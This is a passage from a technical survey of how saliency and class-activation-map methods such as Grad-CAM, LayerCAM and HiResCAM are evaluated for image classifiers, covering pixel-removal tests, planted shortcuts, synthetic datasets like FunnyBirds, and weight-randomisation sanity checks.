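Before the extra training, the four best methods were all activation maps. Afterwards, integrated gradients from noise ranked first. The activation maps stayed in the same order, including a tie between Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM, whose maps are identical at the last layer of a ResNet-50. The extra training therefore matters more for comparing activation maps with pixel-level methods than for choosing among activation maps.

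All of these correlations are low. At the last layer of a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM gives each cell's exact contribution before ReLU is applied, so much of the shortfall probably arises in mapping cells to pixels. BagNet-33's higher correlation of 0.797 supports this. BagNet-33 scores small patches of the image separately and averages the scores, so its map is in effect an original class activation map with very narrow receptive fields.

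The ranking of methods hardly changed when Hesse and colleagues used noise or blur instead of zeros, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96. Rankings are much less stable under ordinary deletion, although Hesse and colleagues retrained the network for each fill and tried only three fills. The test removes one patch at a time, so if a photograph shows two dogs, deleting either may barely lower the score for "dog", and a map that highlights both will look wrong. The test also ignores detail within a patch. With 64 patches instead of 16, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to be useful.

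### F-Fidelity

*F-Fidelity* (2024) allows more pixels to be removed. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues further train a copy of the network on images with up to a fixed share of their pixels removed at random. The test then removes a random sample of the highlighted pixels, within the same limit. If the limit is 10%, the tester can remove at most 102 pixels from a 32 × 32 image. To test the highest-scoring half of a map (512 pixels), the tester removes up to that many of them at random, repeats this several times and averages the drop in accuracy. A second score does the same for the pixels outside the highlighted region.

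The further training does not use the maps, so one copy can be used to test every method, and it has had no chance to learn from the information in their masks. But the limit controls only how many pixels are missing, not where they are, so a sample from one highlighted region is still more concentrated than pixels drawn from the whole image. The maps also come from the original network, while the accuracy is measured on the copy, so a milder form of the mismatch in ROAR remains.

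To check the test, Zheng and colleagues replaced more and more of each Grad-CAM map with noise, from 0% to 100%. More noise should make a map worse, so the correct order is known as long as the original maps are better than noise. The table shows how closely each test's ranking matched that order when the test removed highlighted pixels from images in two datasets. A score of 1 means the correct order and −1 means the exact reverse (the paper uses the opposite signs).

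| Test | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| Limited random removal, no extra training | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Ordinary removal and ROAR both ranked noisier maps higher on CIFAR-100. Ordinary removal probably did so because noise scatters the removed pixels, which can disrupt a network not trained on such images more than a single hole does. Retraining should prevent that, and the results for random rectangles suggest that ROAR would rank the cleaner, more compact maps higher. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's actual ranking to the leak through the mask's shape and possible problems in training. The leak is a plausible explanation because noise would blur the shape that reveals the class, but they did not test it separately for these maps.

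When the tests removed pixels outside the highlighted region instead, all four recovered the correct order on both datasets. This suggests that the original Grad-CAM maps contained useful information and the failures came from the tests. But the experiment compares Grad-CAM only with damaged versions of itself, so it does not show whether F-Fidelity can separate Grad-CAM from close competitors such as LayerCAM.

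## Tests in which the regions used are known in advance

Zheng and colleagues added noise to Grad-CAM maps, which produces maps with a known order of quality but does not show which pixels the network used. Some experimenters cut connections inside the network, or control what the images and labels contain, so that they know part of the correct map in advance.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

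Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM can highlight regions with no effect on the score, and they tested whether this problem persists after training. They removed the last pooling step of VGG-16, set the weights from the bottom nine of the resulting 14 rows of cells permanently to zero, and trained the network on ImageNet. In this network, the masked one described earlier, the lowest 24% of the image cannot affect any class score. It is still a realistic classifier, since its top prediction was right on 66.5% of validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

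The test images have an animal in the unseen strip as well as above it. For a dataset called STACK-MIX, Taimeskhanov and colleagues joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another of the same class. For STACK-GEN, they had the image generator DALL·E 3 draw one animal on top of another of the same kind. Each dataset has 100 images. The measure compares the unseen strip with the whole enlarged map L:

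$$\mu = \frac{\lVert L_{\text{unseen}} \rVert}{\lVert L \rVert}$$

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The table gives the averages as percentages, and lower is better.

| Map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
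| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

These figures are not shares of the map's total brightness, and a perfectly even map would score √0.24, or about 49%. Grad-CAM's 22.7% corresponds to a strip roughly 40% as bright as the rest of the map, which is still a serious error for a region the network cannot use. Eigen-CAM does no better than an even map. It uses nothing after the feature maps, so the cut can affect it only through training. Opti-CAM's poor result fits the weakness in its objective described earlier.

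HiResCAM's score of zero follows from its formula. Its enlarged map is also blank over a large band of the image that can affect the network's output, but the test does not penalise this because it counts only false highlights. A map with a single bright pixel at the top would also score zero.

Ordinary VGG networks also weight the same channel differently in different places, and the cut is an extreme case of this. Few trained networks give no weight to two thirds of their cells, so Grad-CAM's errors on an unaltered VGG may be smaller.

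### Grids of images

A less invasive design puts several photographs into one picture. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used a test called the Grid Pointing Game, or GridPG. They arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid, choosing only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. They then computed a map for one of the four classes and measured how much of its positive value fell in the right quarter. If A⁺(p) is the positive value at pixel p and x_i is the quarter containing class i, the score is

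$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)}$$

A map confined to the right quarter scores 1, and an even map scores 0.25.

However, the network still processes the whole grid, so its score for a class may depend on a quarter that shows another class. In one grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners, covering parts of one dog changed the score for the other dog's breed, so a map that highlighted both dogs may have been right.

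Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version, DiFull, in which the quarters cannot influence one another. Each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately, and each quarter has its own output layer. They also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. A map for the top left output should highlight only that corner, even though the bottom right shows the same class.

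Grad-CAM does poorly on this test. Suppose a "dog" channel has an activation of 3 in the top left and bottom right corners and 0 elsewhere, and the top left output multiplies the activation in its own corner by 1. The gradients are [1 0 / 0 0]. Grad-CAM averages them to a channel weight of 0.25 and gives the map [0.75 0 / 0 0.75], which scores 0.5. LayerCAM keeps each gradient at its own position and gives [3 0 / 0 0], which scores 1. In experiments on VGG11 and ResNet18, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM all did worse on DiFull than on GridPG at the last layer, because they highlighted both copies. LayerCAM did not have this problem.

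For ResNet18, the redesign itself makes this error possible. The original network averages each channel over the whole picture, so a dog in either corner raises the score and Grad-CAM is right to highlight both. DiFull tests Grad-CAM when later layers treat positions differently, as they do in the masked VGG, so it is not evidence against Grad-CAM at the last layer of a standard ResNet. A third version, DiPart, keeps the separate outputs but lets the filters overlap the borders between photographs, as in an ordinary network. Its results were very similar to DiFull's.

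#### Comparing methods at the same layer

Rao and colleagues also found that much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over pixel-level methods comes from the layer it is applied to. Grad-CAM usually explains only the short part of the network after the last feature maps, while integrated gradients and gradient times input usually explain the whole network. Both of these did poorly on GridPG when applied to pixels, but they located the correct quarter about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to the last feature maps. (Gradient times input at that layer is the product HiResCAM uses.) Grad-CAM did much worse when applied to early layers.

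Smoothness accounts for some of the remaining difference. On VGG11, pixel-level integrated gradients beat last-layer Grad-CAM on GridPG after blurring with a window 257 pixels wide on 448 × 448 images. The two methods' scores also became more closely related across grids, with their rank correlation rising from 0.34 to 0.80. Blurring helped integrated gradients on ResNet18 too, but did not consistently help gradient times input. Rao and colleagues traced this inconsistency to batch normalisation, which rescales activations between layers. The benefit for gradient times input also disappeared on a VGG11 with batch normalisation.

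A fair comparison of two methods therefore has to use the same layer for both. A difference between Grad-CAM at the last layer and another method at the input may have little to do with their formulas. Even with the same layer, grids test only whether a map highlights the right photograph. A map that filled the correct quarter evenly would get a perfect score without showing which part of the dog mattered, a limit that Rao and colleagues acknowledge.

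### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses rendered images of 50 invented bird species to test maps on the parts of an object. Each species has a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Because software renders the scenes, it can draw the same bird without its beak and leave no patch of grey or blurred pixels in its place.

A bird with no beak would be unfamiliar to a network trained only on complete birds, so Hesse and colleagues removed up to five randomly chosen parts from the birds in half of the 50,000 training images. If the remaining parts fitted several species, all of those species were counted as correct. With this training, the maps and the test results come from the same network, unlike in ROAR.

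The main test of faithfulness removes one part at a time and records how far the class score falls. It then compares the falls with the total map value on each part. If ρ is the rank correlation between the two, averaged over the images, the score is

$$\text{Correctness} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

Suppose removing the beak lowers the score most, followed by the wings, tail, feet and eyes, while the map ranks them wings, tail, beak, feet, eyes. The rank correlation is 0.7 and the correctness is 0.85. A map whose ranking was unrelated to the drops in score would have a correctness of about 0.5.

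The *completeness* score measures whether the parts a map highlights are enough for the prediction, whether removing them changes it, and whether the map avoids highlighting irrelevant parts. The *contrastivity* score uses two species that each share two different parts with the bird in the picture. It tests whether each species' map puts more weight on the parts that species shares with the bird than the other species' map does. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM and integrated gradients at the pixel level, on 500 test images.

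| Network and map | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| VGG16, integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50, integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| ViT-B/16, integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

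Grad-CAM did best on VGG16, where nothing guarantees its accuracy, and much worse on ResNet-50, where its last-layer map is exact for cells. A correctness of 0.55 means a rank correlation of only 0.1. As in the later test with missing patches, the most likely cause is the conversion from cells to pixels, since a beak or an eye can be smaller than a cell. BagNet also did well here, with a mean of 0.90, the highest of the 24 combinations of network and method.

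But coarse cells cannot be the whole explanation, because integrated gradients did little better on correctness with ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues found that every method was weak on correctness, and suggest that a map may be too crude a summary of the network. Their answer key has the same limitation, because removing one part at a time treats each part as if it acted alone, whereas a network may need a particular beak together with a particular tail.

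Grad-CAM's contrastivity on the vision transformer was 0.48, about chance level. Its maps often highlighted important parts of the bird but did not reliably show which species those parts were evidence for.

The birds are cartoons with clearly separated parts, and the networks learned to ignore the background almost completely. For this reason, the results hardly changed when Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts. In photographs, the background often does help the classifier, so a method may fail in ways that do not show up on this dataset. Hesse and colleagues recommend using natural images alongside it.

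### Testing the metrics themselves

If the correct map is known, it can also be used to check which of the usual metrics are reliable. Domeniconi and colleagues made a dataset for this purpose. Each image shows a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, on a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The shape's colour, size, rotation and position are random. All six classes share the same backgrounds, so the background cannot help a network tell them apart, and the test images use backgrounds the network has not seen.

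They trained four networks, which reached about 99% accuracy, and took the marked shape as the correct map. Five activation-map methods and five others supplied the maps to be judged. Domeniconi and colleagues measured each map's quality by its cosine similarity to the correct one, which is 1 when the two have the same pattern and 0 when they do not overlap:

$$\mathrm{sim}(L, G) = \frac{\sum_p L_p \, G_p}{\lVert L \rVert \, \lVert G \rVert}$$

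L is the map and G is the correct map. They then tested how closely each metric, computed without G, tracked the similarity between L and G. They repeated the test on FunnyBirds, using the mean score from the previous table as the standard.

One of the metrics was their own ARCC, which is ADCC with ROAD in place of Average Drop:

$$\mathrm{ARCC} = 3 \left( \frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{ROAD}} \right)^{-1}$$

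A map with a coherency of 0.9, a complexity of 0.3 and a ROAD score of 0.525 has an ARCC of 0.675.

On the shapes, ARCC correlated most with the correct answer and Average Drop least, with ADCC in between. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD were about equal, and Average Drop was again last. Average Drop's poor results on two very different datasets are good evidence against relying on it, and they weaken the many published comparisons based on it.

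The evidence for preferring ARCC to ROAD is weaker. Unlike ROAD, ARCC depends on the map's values as well as their order. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which brightens its dim areas, ROAD stayed at 0.71 while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. This sensitivity helps when the correct region is a small shape, because ARCC's complexity term rewards compact maps. The tie on FunnyBirds suggests that ARCC's advantage depends on the dataset.

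The activation maps also came from the end of each network's shallowest stage, where such maps are noisy. A metric that separates good maps from noisy ones at that stage may not be able to rank the smoother maps from the last layer.

### What 99% accuracy proves

The test assumes that the networks used the shape. Their 99% accuracy establishes part of this, because a classifier that used only the background would be right about one time in six. The networks must therefore have used something in the shape or at its edge.

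They may not have used *all* of the shape. One corner may be enough to tell a triangle from a square, and a short stretch of curved edge identifies a circle. A network could combine such a detail with a small patch of the interior, which shows whether the shape is filled, and ignore the rest.

A faithful map of that network would score poorly. If it evenly highlighted a quarter of the shape's area and nothing else, its cosine similarity to the whole shape would be √0.25 = 0.5. An inaccurate map that evenly covered the whole shape and three times as much background would also score 0.5. A map that evenly highlighted only the whole shape would score 1, even though the network didn't use three quarters of the highlighted area.

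Empty shapes are also a problem, because to recognise an empty circle a network has to detect that the fill is missing, and the evidence for this is the background inside the outline. If the correct map contains only the drawn pixels, highlighting that background counts as an error.

The dataset is therefore better for detecting maps that highlight irrelevant background far from the shape than for ranking maps that differ within the shape. Testing networks on images with pieces of the shapes removed would show which pieces mattered, provided the networks had been trained on images with such gaps. FunnyBirds does this for whole parts of a bird, but it assumes that the parts act separately.

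High accuracy on a whole region can also be misleading. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues re-examined a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicted the animal. The dataset's creators had found that a network could classify the backgrounds alone, and concluded that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also highly accurate on the animals alone. Either region was sufficient, so accuracy could not show which one the network used on a complete picture.

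### Planted shortcuts

To make the original images useless for predicting the labels, Zhou, Booth and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species and kept each label with probability r, switching it otherwise. Without some new clue, no network can then have an expected accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. They set r to 0.5, which made the labels random, and planted a clue by altering a known region of every image with a positive label. The alteration was a watermark, a blur, added noise, or a change of brightness or hue.

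Of 100 ResNet-34 networks trained this way, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, which is practically impossible without using the altered region. For those networks, nearly all of a map's value should fall inside the region, whatever its size. This also applies to images without the alteration, because its absence is evidence for the other label.

None of the five methods tested, including Grad-CAM, consistently met this standard. The best was SHAP, a pixel-level method based on Shapley values. On average, it put 69% of its value inside regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. When the mark is smaller than a cell of the Grad-CAM map, some of the map's value inevitably falls outside the mark, so a low percentage does not necessarily mean that the map highlights the wrong place.

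Grad-CAM did better in an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), which compared methods on networks for which the relative importance of some features was known. Grad-CAM and plain gradients were the least likely to highlight unimportant features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues dispute one of the benchmark's assumptions, that a network trained to recognise scenes will use a pasted object whenever the object also predicts the label, because the scene alone may be enough. Their objection affects conclusions about which features the maps miss more than it affects the finding about false highlights.

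#### When nobody knows what to look for

In practice, developers want maps to reveal shortcuts they do not already suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation do this. They did not test activation maps, so their results apply to these only by analogy.

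The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To test whether a network relied on this mark, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the mark if it reassigned more than 85% of these images to the marked class, and as not relying on it if it reassigned fewer than 10%.

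The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, but they also did so for networks that did not rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one showing only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. On X-rays of hands, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the network that relied on the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 for the one that did not. On photographs of dogs, plain gradients matched the ideal map better for the network that did not rely on the tag (0.76) than for the one that did (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

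They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend using various dog classifiers. For networks with a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not people had been warned about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the faulty networks.

A later experiment suggests why a highlighted mark is weak evidence. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, on half of each animal's images, or on no images. Networks trained under the first condition clearly used the watermark, since their AUROC (the chance that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped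 predicting the class.

Yet the maps looked much the same in all three conditions. For five pixel-level methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the map highlighted that area. Whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the network. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a map may legitimately highlight a watermark that does not predict the class, because the network may use it to correct for the watermark's effect on the fur underneath, but this cannot explain the maps from networks trained on images without watermarks.

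Activation maps might do better, because they weight deep features by their effect on a class, and a channel that responds to an irrelevant watermark should get a weight near zero. But a bright watermark may also disturb channels that matter for other reasons. Repeating the experiment with Grad-CAM and HiResCAM at the last layer would settle this and take little compute.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to Adebayo and colleagues that maps may contain evidence of a shortcut even when people cannot see that evidence. They trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, computed integrated-gradients maps, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the maps. On a dataset of simple three-dimensional shapes, the classifier could tell from a single map whether an unseen network had the shortcut at least 98%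 of the time. This held even for pictures that lacked the shortcut's mark and came from classes the shortcut did not involve. On a dataset of flat shapes, overall accuracy was between 72% and 83%.

Cardozo and colleagues show that the information is there, but their classifier was trained on 140 networks, half of which had the shortcut it was meant to detect. A developer who has one network and doesn't know what is wrong with it has no comparable set of networks to train on.

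A developer who suspects that a model relies on a particular mark can test this more directly than any heatmap can, by adding the mark to some images, removing it from others and seeing whether the predictions change. Maps are most useful before that point, for suggesting which marks to test. Even a map that often highlights harmless marks can do this, provided the developer tests each highlighted mark before concluding that the model relies on it.

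## Tests that randomise the model's weights

A developer who has no planted shortcut or known answer to check a heatmap against can still compare a trained network with an untrained one. If the heatmap looks much the same after the developer replaces the trained weights with random numbers, it contains little information about what the network learned. An edge detector is the extreme case, because its outlines often look convincing but do not depend on a network at all.

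*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into three tests. In *cascading randomisation*, the tester randomises the final layer, then the next layer down as well, and continues until no trained weights are left, computing a new map after each step. This took 17 steps on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. *Independent randomisation* changes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others, to show which layers a map depends on.

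The *label test* trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. That network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps cannot reflect a real link between objects and labels. If a method gives similar maps for a network trained on the correct labels, those maps do not show such a link either.

### Why Grad-CAM passed and Guided Grad-CAM failed

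Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps before and after randomisation in several ways. Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels, and they computed it both with the maps' signs and with absolute values. Another measure compares the directions of edges. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares the maps A and B window by window:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \ell \cdot s, \qquad s = \frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

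The factor ℓ compares the average values of the two windows and is 1 when they are equal. The factor s compares their patterns, and c is a small constant.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed however many layers were randomised. On an X-ray from a bone-age dataset, guided backpropagation produced almost indistinguishable images for a trained network and one with random weights.

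Guided Grad-CAM fails these tests because it multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by a guided-backpropagation image. That image mostly reproduces the edges in the photograph, whether or not the weights are trained. The Grad-CAM map varies smoothly, so it can brighten or dim whole areas but cannot move an edge. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the maps from all methods that leave the gradients unmodified changed when the weights were randomised. This also suggests that guided backpropagation's altered backward pass is the cause.

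Grad-CAM by itself contains no such image. It weights each channel by the average of gradients that have passed back through the randomised layers. Randomising therefore changes the weights and their signs, so ReLU keeps different cells. In the label test, Grad-CAM's maps broke up into more separate patches.

By SSIM, unlike the other measures, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed, probably because they are smooth. Adebayo and colleagues used windows five pixels wide, while one cell of Inception v3's last grid is about 37 pixels wide. An enlarged map is almost flat within such a window, so the variances and the covariance are close to zero, and s is close to c / c = 1 whatever the maps show.

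### Ten activation maps on brain scans

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran cascading randomisation on 60 brain scans, with five random draws of the weights. The table gives the average rank correlation with the original map, ignoring its sign, so lower values mean a larger change. SVD-Grad-CAM and PCG-CAM, which are new here, decompose the gradients and then reduce them to one weight per channel.

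| Map | Classifier only | Down to block 6 (middle) | Down to block 3 (shallow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| SVD-Grad-CAM | 0.331 | 0.260 | 0.302 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 0.307 | 0.348 | 0.347 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 0.280 | 0.264 | 0.362 |
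| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |
| PCG-CAM | 0.244 | 0.315 | 0.309 |

The methods differ most at the first stage, when only the classifier's weights are random and the feature maps are unchanged. Most of the differences follow from the methods' formulas.

Eigen-CAM scored 1.000 because it uses only the feature maps, which the network computes before it reaches the classifier. The score would have been the same for any image and any random draw.

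**LayerCAM (0.920).** LayerCAM sets negative gradients to zero, so the weights at each cell are never negative. If w_k is the weight of channel k at a cell and w̄ is the average over channels, the cell's value is

$$\sum_k w_k A^k = \bar{w} \sum_k A^k + \sum_k (w_k - \bar{w}) A^k$$

The first part is the total activation at the cell, scaled by w̄, and it looks much the same for any classifier. The second part depends on the classifier, but its positive and negative terms largely cancel. They would cancel exactly if all channels were equally active at the cell, but activation differs between channels, so some of the second part remains. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM keep negative gradients, so under a random classifier their average weight is close to zero and the first part nearly disappears.

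**Grad-CAM++ (0.683)** also discards negative gradients, so its maps share this constant part. They may have changed more than LayerCAM's because Swish activations can give a few channels very large weights, and a new classifier can change which channels those are.

**XGrad-CAM (0.487).** XGrad-CAM keeps the signs of the gradients but divides by each channel's total activation, which does not depend on the classifier. With Swish, some totals are close to zero, and dividing by them probably makes the same few channels dominate the map before and after the classifier is randomised. The new classifier can still change their signs and relative sizes.

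Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues conclude that image structure, rather than what the model learned, largely determines the Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM maps. The first column does not support a claim that strong, because the network also learned its feature maps, and the correlations fell to 0.539 and 0.553 once randomisation reached the layers that produce them. The evidence does show that neither map depends much on how the classifier uses the features, which is a serious fault in an explanation of a classification.

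Of the eight existing methods in the study, LayerCAM most often had its brightest point inside the tumour, in 30.7% of scans. This is less impressive because its map would have looked much the same with a random classifier. However, the study applied LayerCAM at the deepest layer, not at the shallower ones it was designed for.

The differences among the lowest six scores are less informative. At the deeper stages, they are smaller than the variation between random draws. Unrelated maps also score above zero because the sign is ignored. For two random maps of 64 cells, the average score would be about 0.1, and higher if the maps were smooth.

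### What the similarity score leaves out

Dropping the signs *within* a map can hide a complete reversal. If every weight in the small two-channel classifier changes sign, its HiResCAM map changes from [4 3 / −1 0] to [−4 −3 / 1 0]. All the evidence for the class becomes evidence against it, and the rank correlation between the two maps is −1. Taking absolute values makes the maps identical, so the correlation becomes 1.

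*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) raised this problem in reply to an earlier version of the randomisation study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). That version had reported that integrated gradients maps barely changed when the weights were randomised on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in these images are black, and integrated gradients with a black starting image gives every black pixel a value of exactly zero. These shared zeros count as agreement when two maps are compared. Two maps of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half their pixels.

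When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomised, which is roughly the correlation between two random vectors multiplied by the same image. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero. Activation maps have a similar problem after ReLU, because cells that are zero in both maps also count as agreement.

Noise distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that if the covariance between two maps is not negative, the expected size of the SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for pure noise. A method can therefore improve its score by producing noisier maps, and the gradients of deep networks already resemble noise.

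Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried two remedies. One averages each method's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. This made gradient-based methods look worse and reduced the largest gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16. The other replaces similarity with complexity, ξ, which measures how evenly a map's values spread over a histogram. With e for the original map and ê for the map after full randomisation, the score is

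$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

A good method should give a less orderly map for a random network, so a positive score is good. No method was consistently best across the networks and datasets.

These versions do not seem to work well for Grad-CAM. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied the original test and both variants to three architectures and got zero or very small scores for Grad-CAM. It concludes that the tests are unsuitable for Grad-CAM and attributes this to noise in gradient-based methods, which is surprising because Grad-CAM maps are smooth. It also treats low scores as good on all three tests, but a complexity score of zero means randomisation left the map's complexity unchanged.

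### When a faithful map should stay similar

A network with random weights still responds to the image. Adebayo and colleagues show this with one random 3 × 3 filter followed by ReLU and a sum. Neighbouring units are all on or all off in a uniform area, so the gradient there is constant. The gradient changes at an edge, where only some units are on, so the edge appears in the map.

Cascading randomisation also leaves the lower layers trained until late in the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no classifier on top of them can use it, so a faithful map should leave the patch dark before and after the upper layers are randomised.

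Binder and colleagues also prove that strong activations tend to keep their influence under random weights. They consider two equally large groups of activations, one at least ten times as strong as the other, and give each activation a random weight from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more of this influence. In a ResNet-34, randomising a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have changed little.

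This may explain why guided backpropagation did badly under randomisation in their experiments but beat plain gradients and integrated gradients when they replaced the highlighted patches with blurred ones. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map responds at all, not to rank the methods whose maps do.

Their argument does not justify LayerCAM's correlation of 0.920. When only the classifier is randomised, HiResCAM at the last layer closely approximates each cell's exact contribution. Its correlation was 0.265, so the contributions themselves must have changed a great deal.

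The task can also make the maps from trained and random networks alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network should use the digit, and a random one will respond to it too, so similar maps may both be right.

They therefore designed tasks in which the trained and random networks should differ. In one, each picture combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A ResNet18 trained on this task reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation had failed the original test but passed this one. In their examples, its maps highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random network.

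This disproves the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. But for photographs of single objects, the method's map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

### Passing does not make a map faithful

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. Passing it is not sufficient, because a program that used the network's weights only to seed a random number generator would produce a completely different map whenever the weights changed, and would get an almost perfect score.

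Grad-CAM, a method in practical use, can also respond to the weights while highlighting regions the classifier ignores. Its map for the small classifier is [1 0 / 0 2], which depends entirely on the weight of 4 at the top left. Changing that weight to −4 makes both active cells negative, so the map is blank after ReLU. Yet the original map is brightest at the bottom right, which the classifier ignores. Grad-CAM also highlighted the bottom strip of the image for the trained VGG-16 whose classifier was cut off from that strip.

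### Small changes to the image

A map can also change too easily. In *CAMERAS*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) argue that gradients at single cells are too sensitive to small changes in activation. Suppose a later layer computes ReLU(a − 1) from one cell's activation a, and a slight change to the image raises a from 0.99 to 1.01. The output rises by only 0.01, but the gradient jumps from 0 to 1 and the cell's HiResCAM value jumps from 0 to 1.01. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the grid, so on a 7 × 7 grid where every other gradient in that channel is 0, the cell's value rises only to about 0.02.

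Averaging makes the map steadier but loses the position of the evidence. Jalwana and colleagues try to get a steady map that keeps the position. They enlarge the image in several steps, average the feature maps and the gradients over the enlarged copies, and then multiply the two averages cell by cell. The problem does not arise at the last layer of a network with global average pooling, because the gradients of the raw class score there are the same for every image.

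A stable map can still be uninformative, since a map with the same value everywhere is perfectly stable. In the adversarial photograph of the boxer and the cat, Grad-CAM kept highlighting the boxer after tiny changes to the image had reduced that class's probability to almost nothing. Someone can also deliberately alter a network so that its maps mislead, without reducing its accuracy.

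## Comparison with human annotation and human use

A simpler test is to compare the heatmap with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. This requires no altered networks or damaged images, and it suits maps meant for finding objects. Researchers disagree about whether a close match is also evidence that the map is faithful to the classifier. In other experiments, researchers give people the maps and measure whether they understand the classifier better or catch more of its errors.

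### Three measures of overlap

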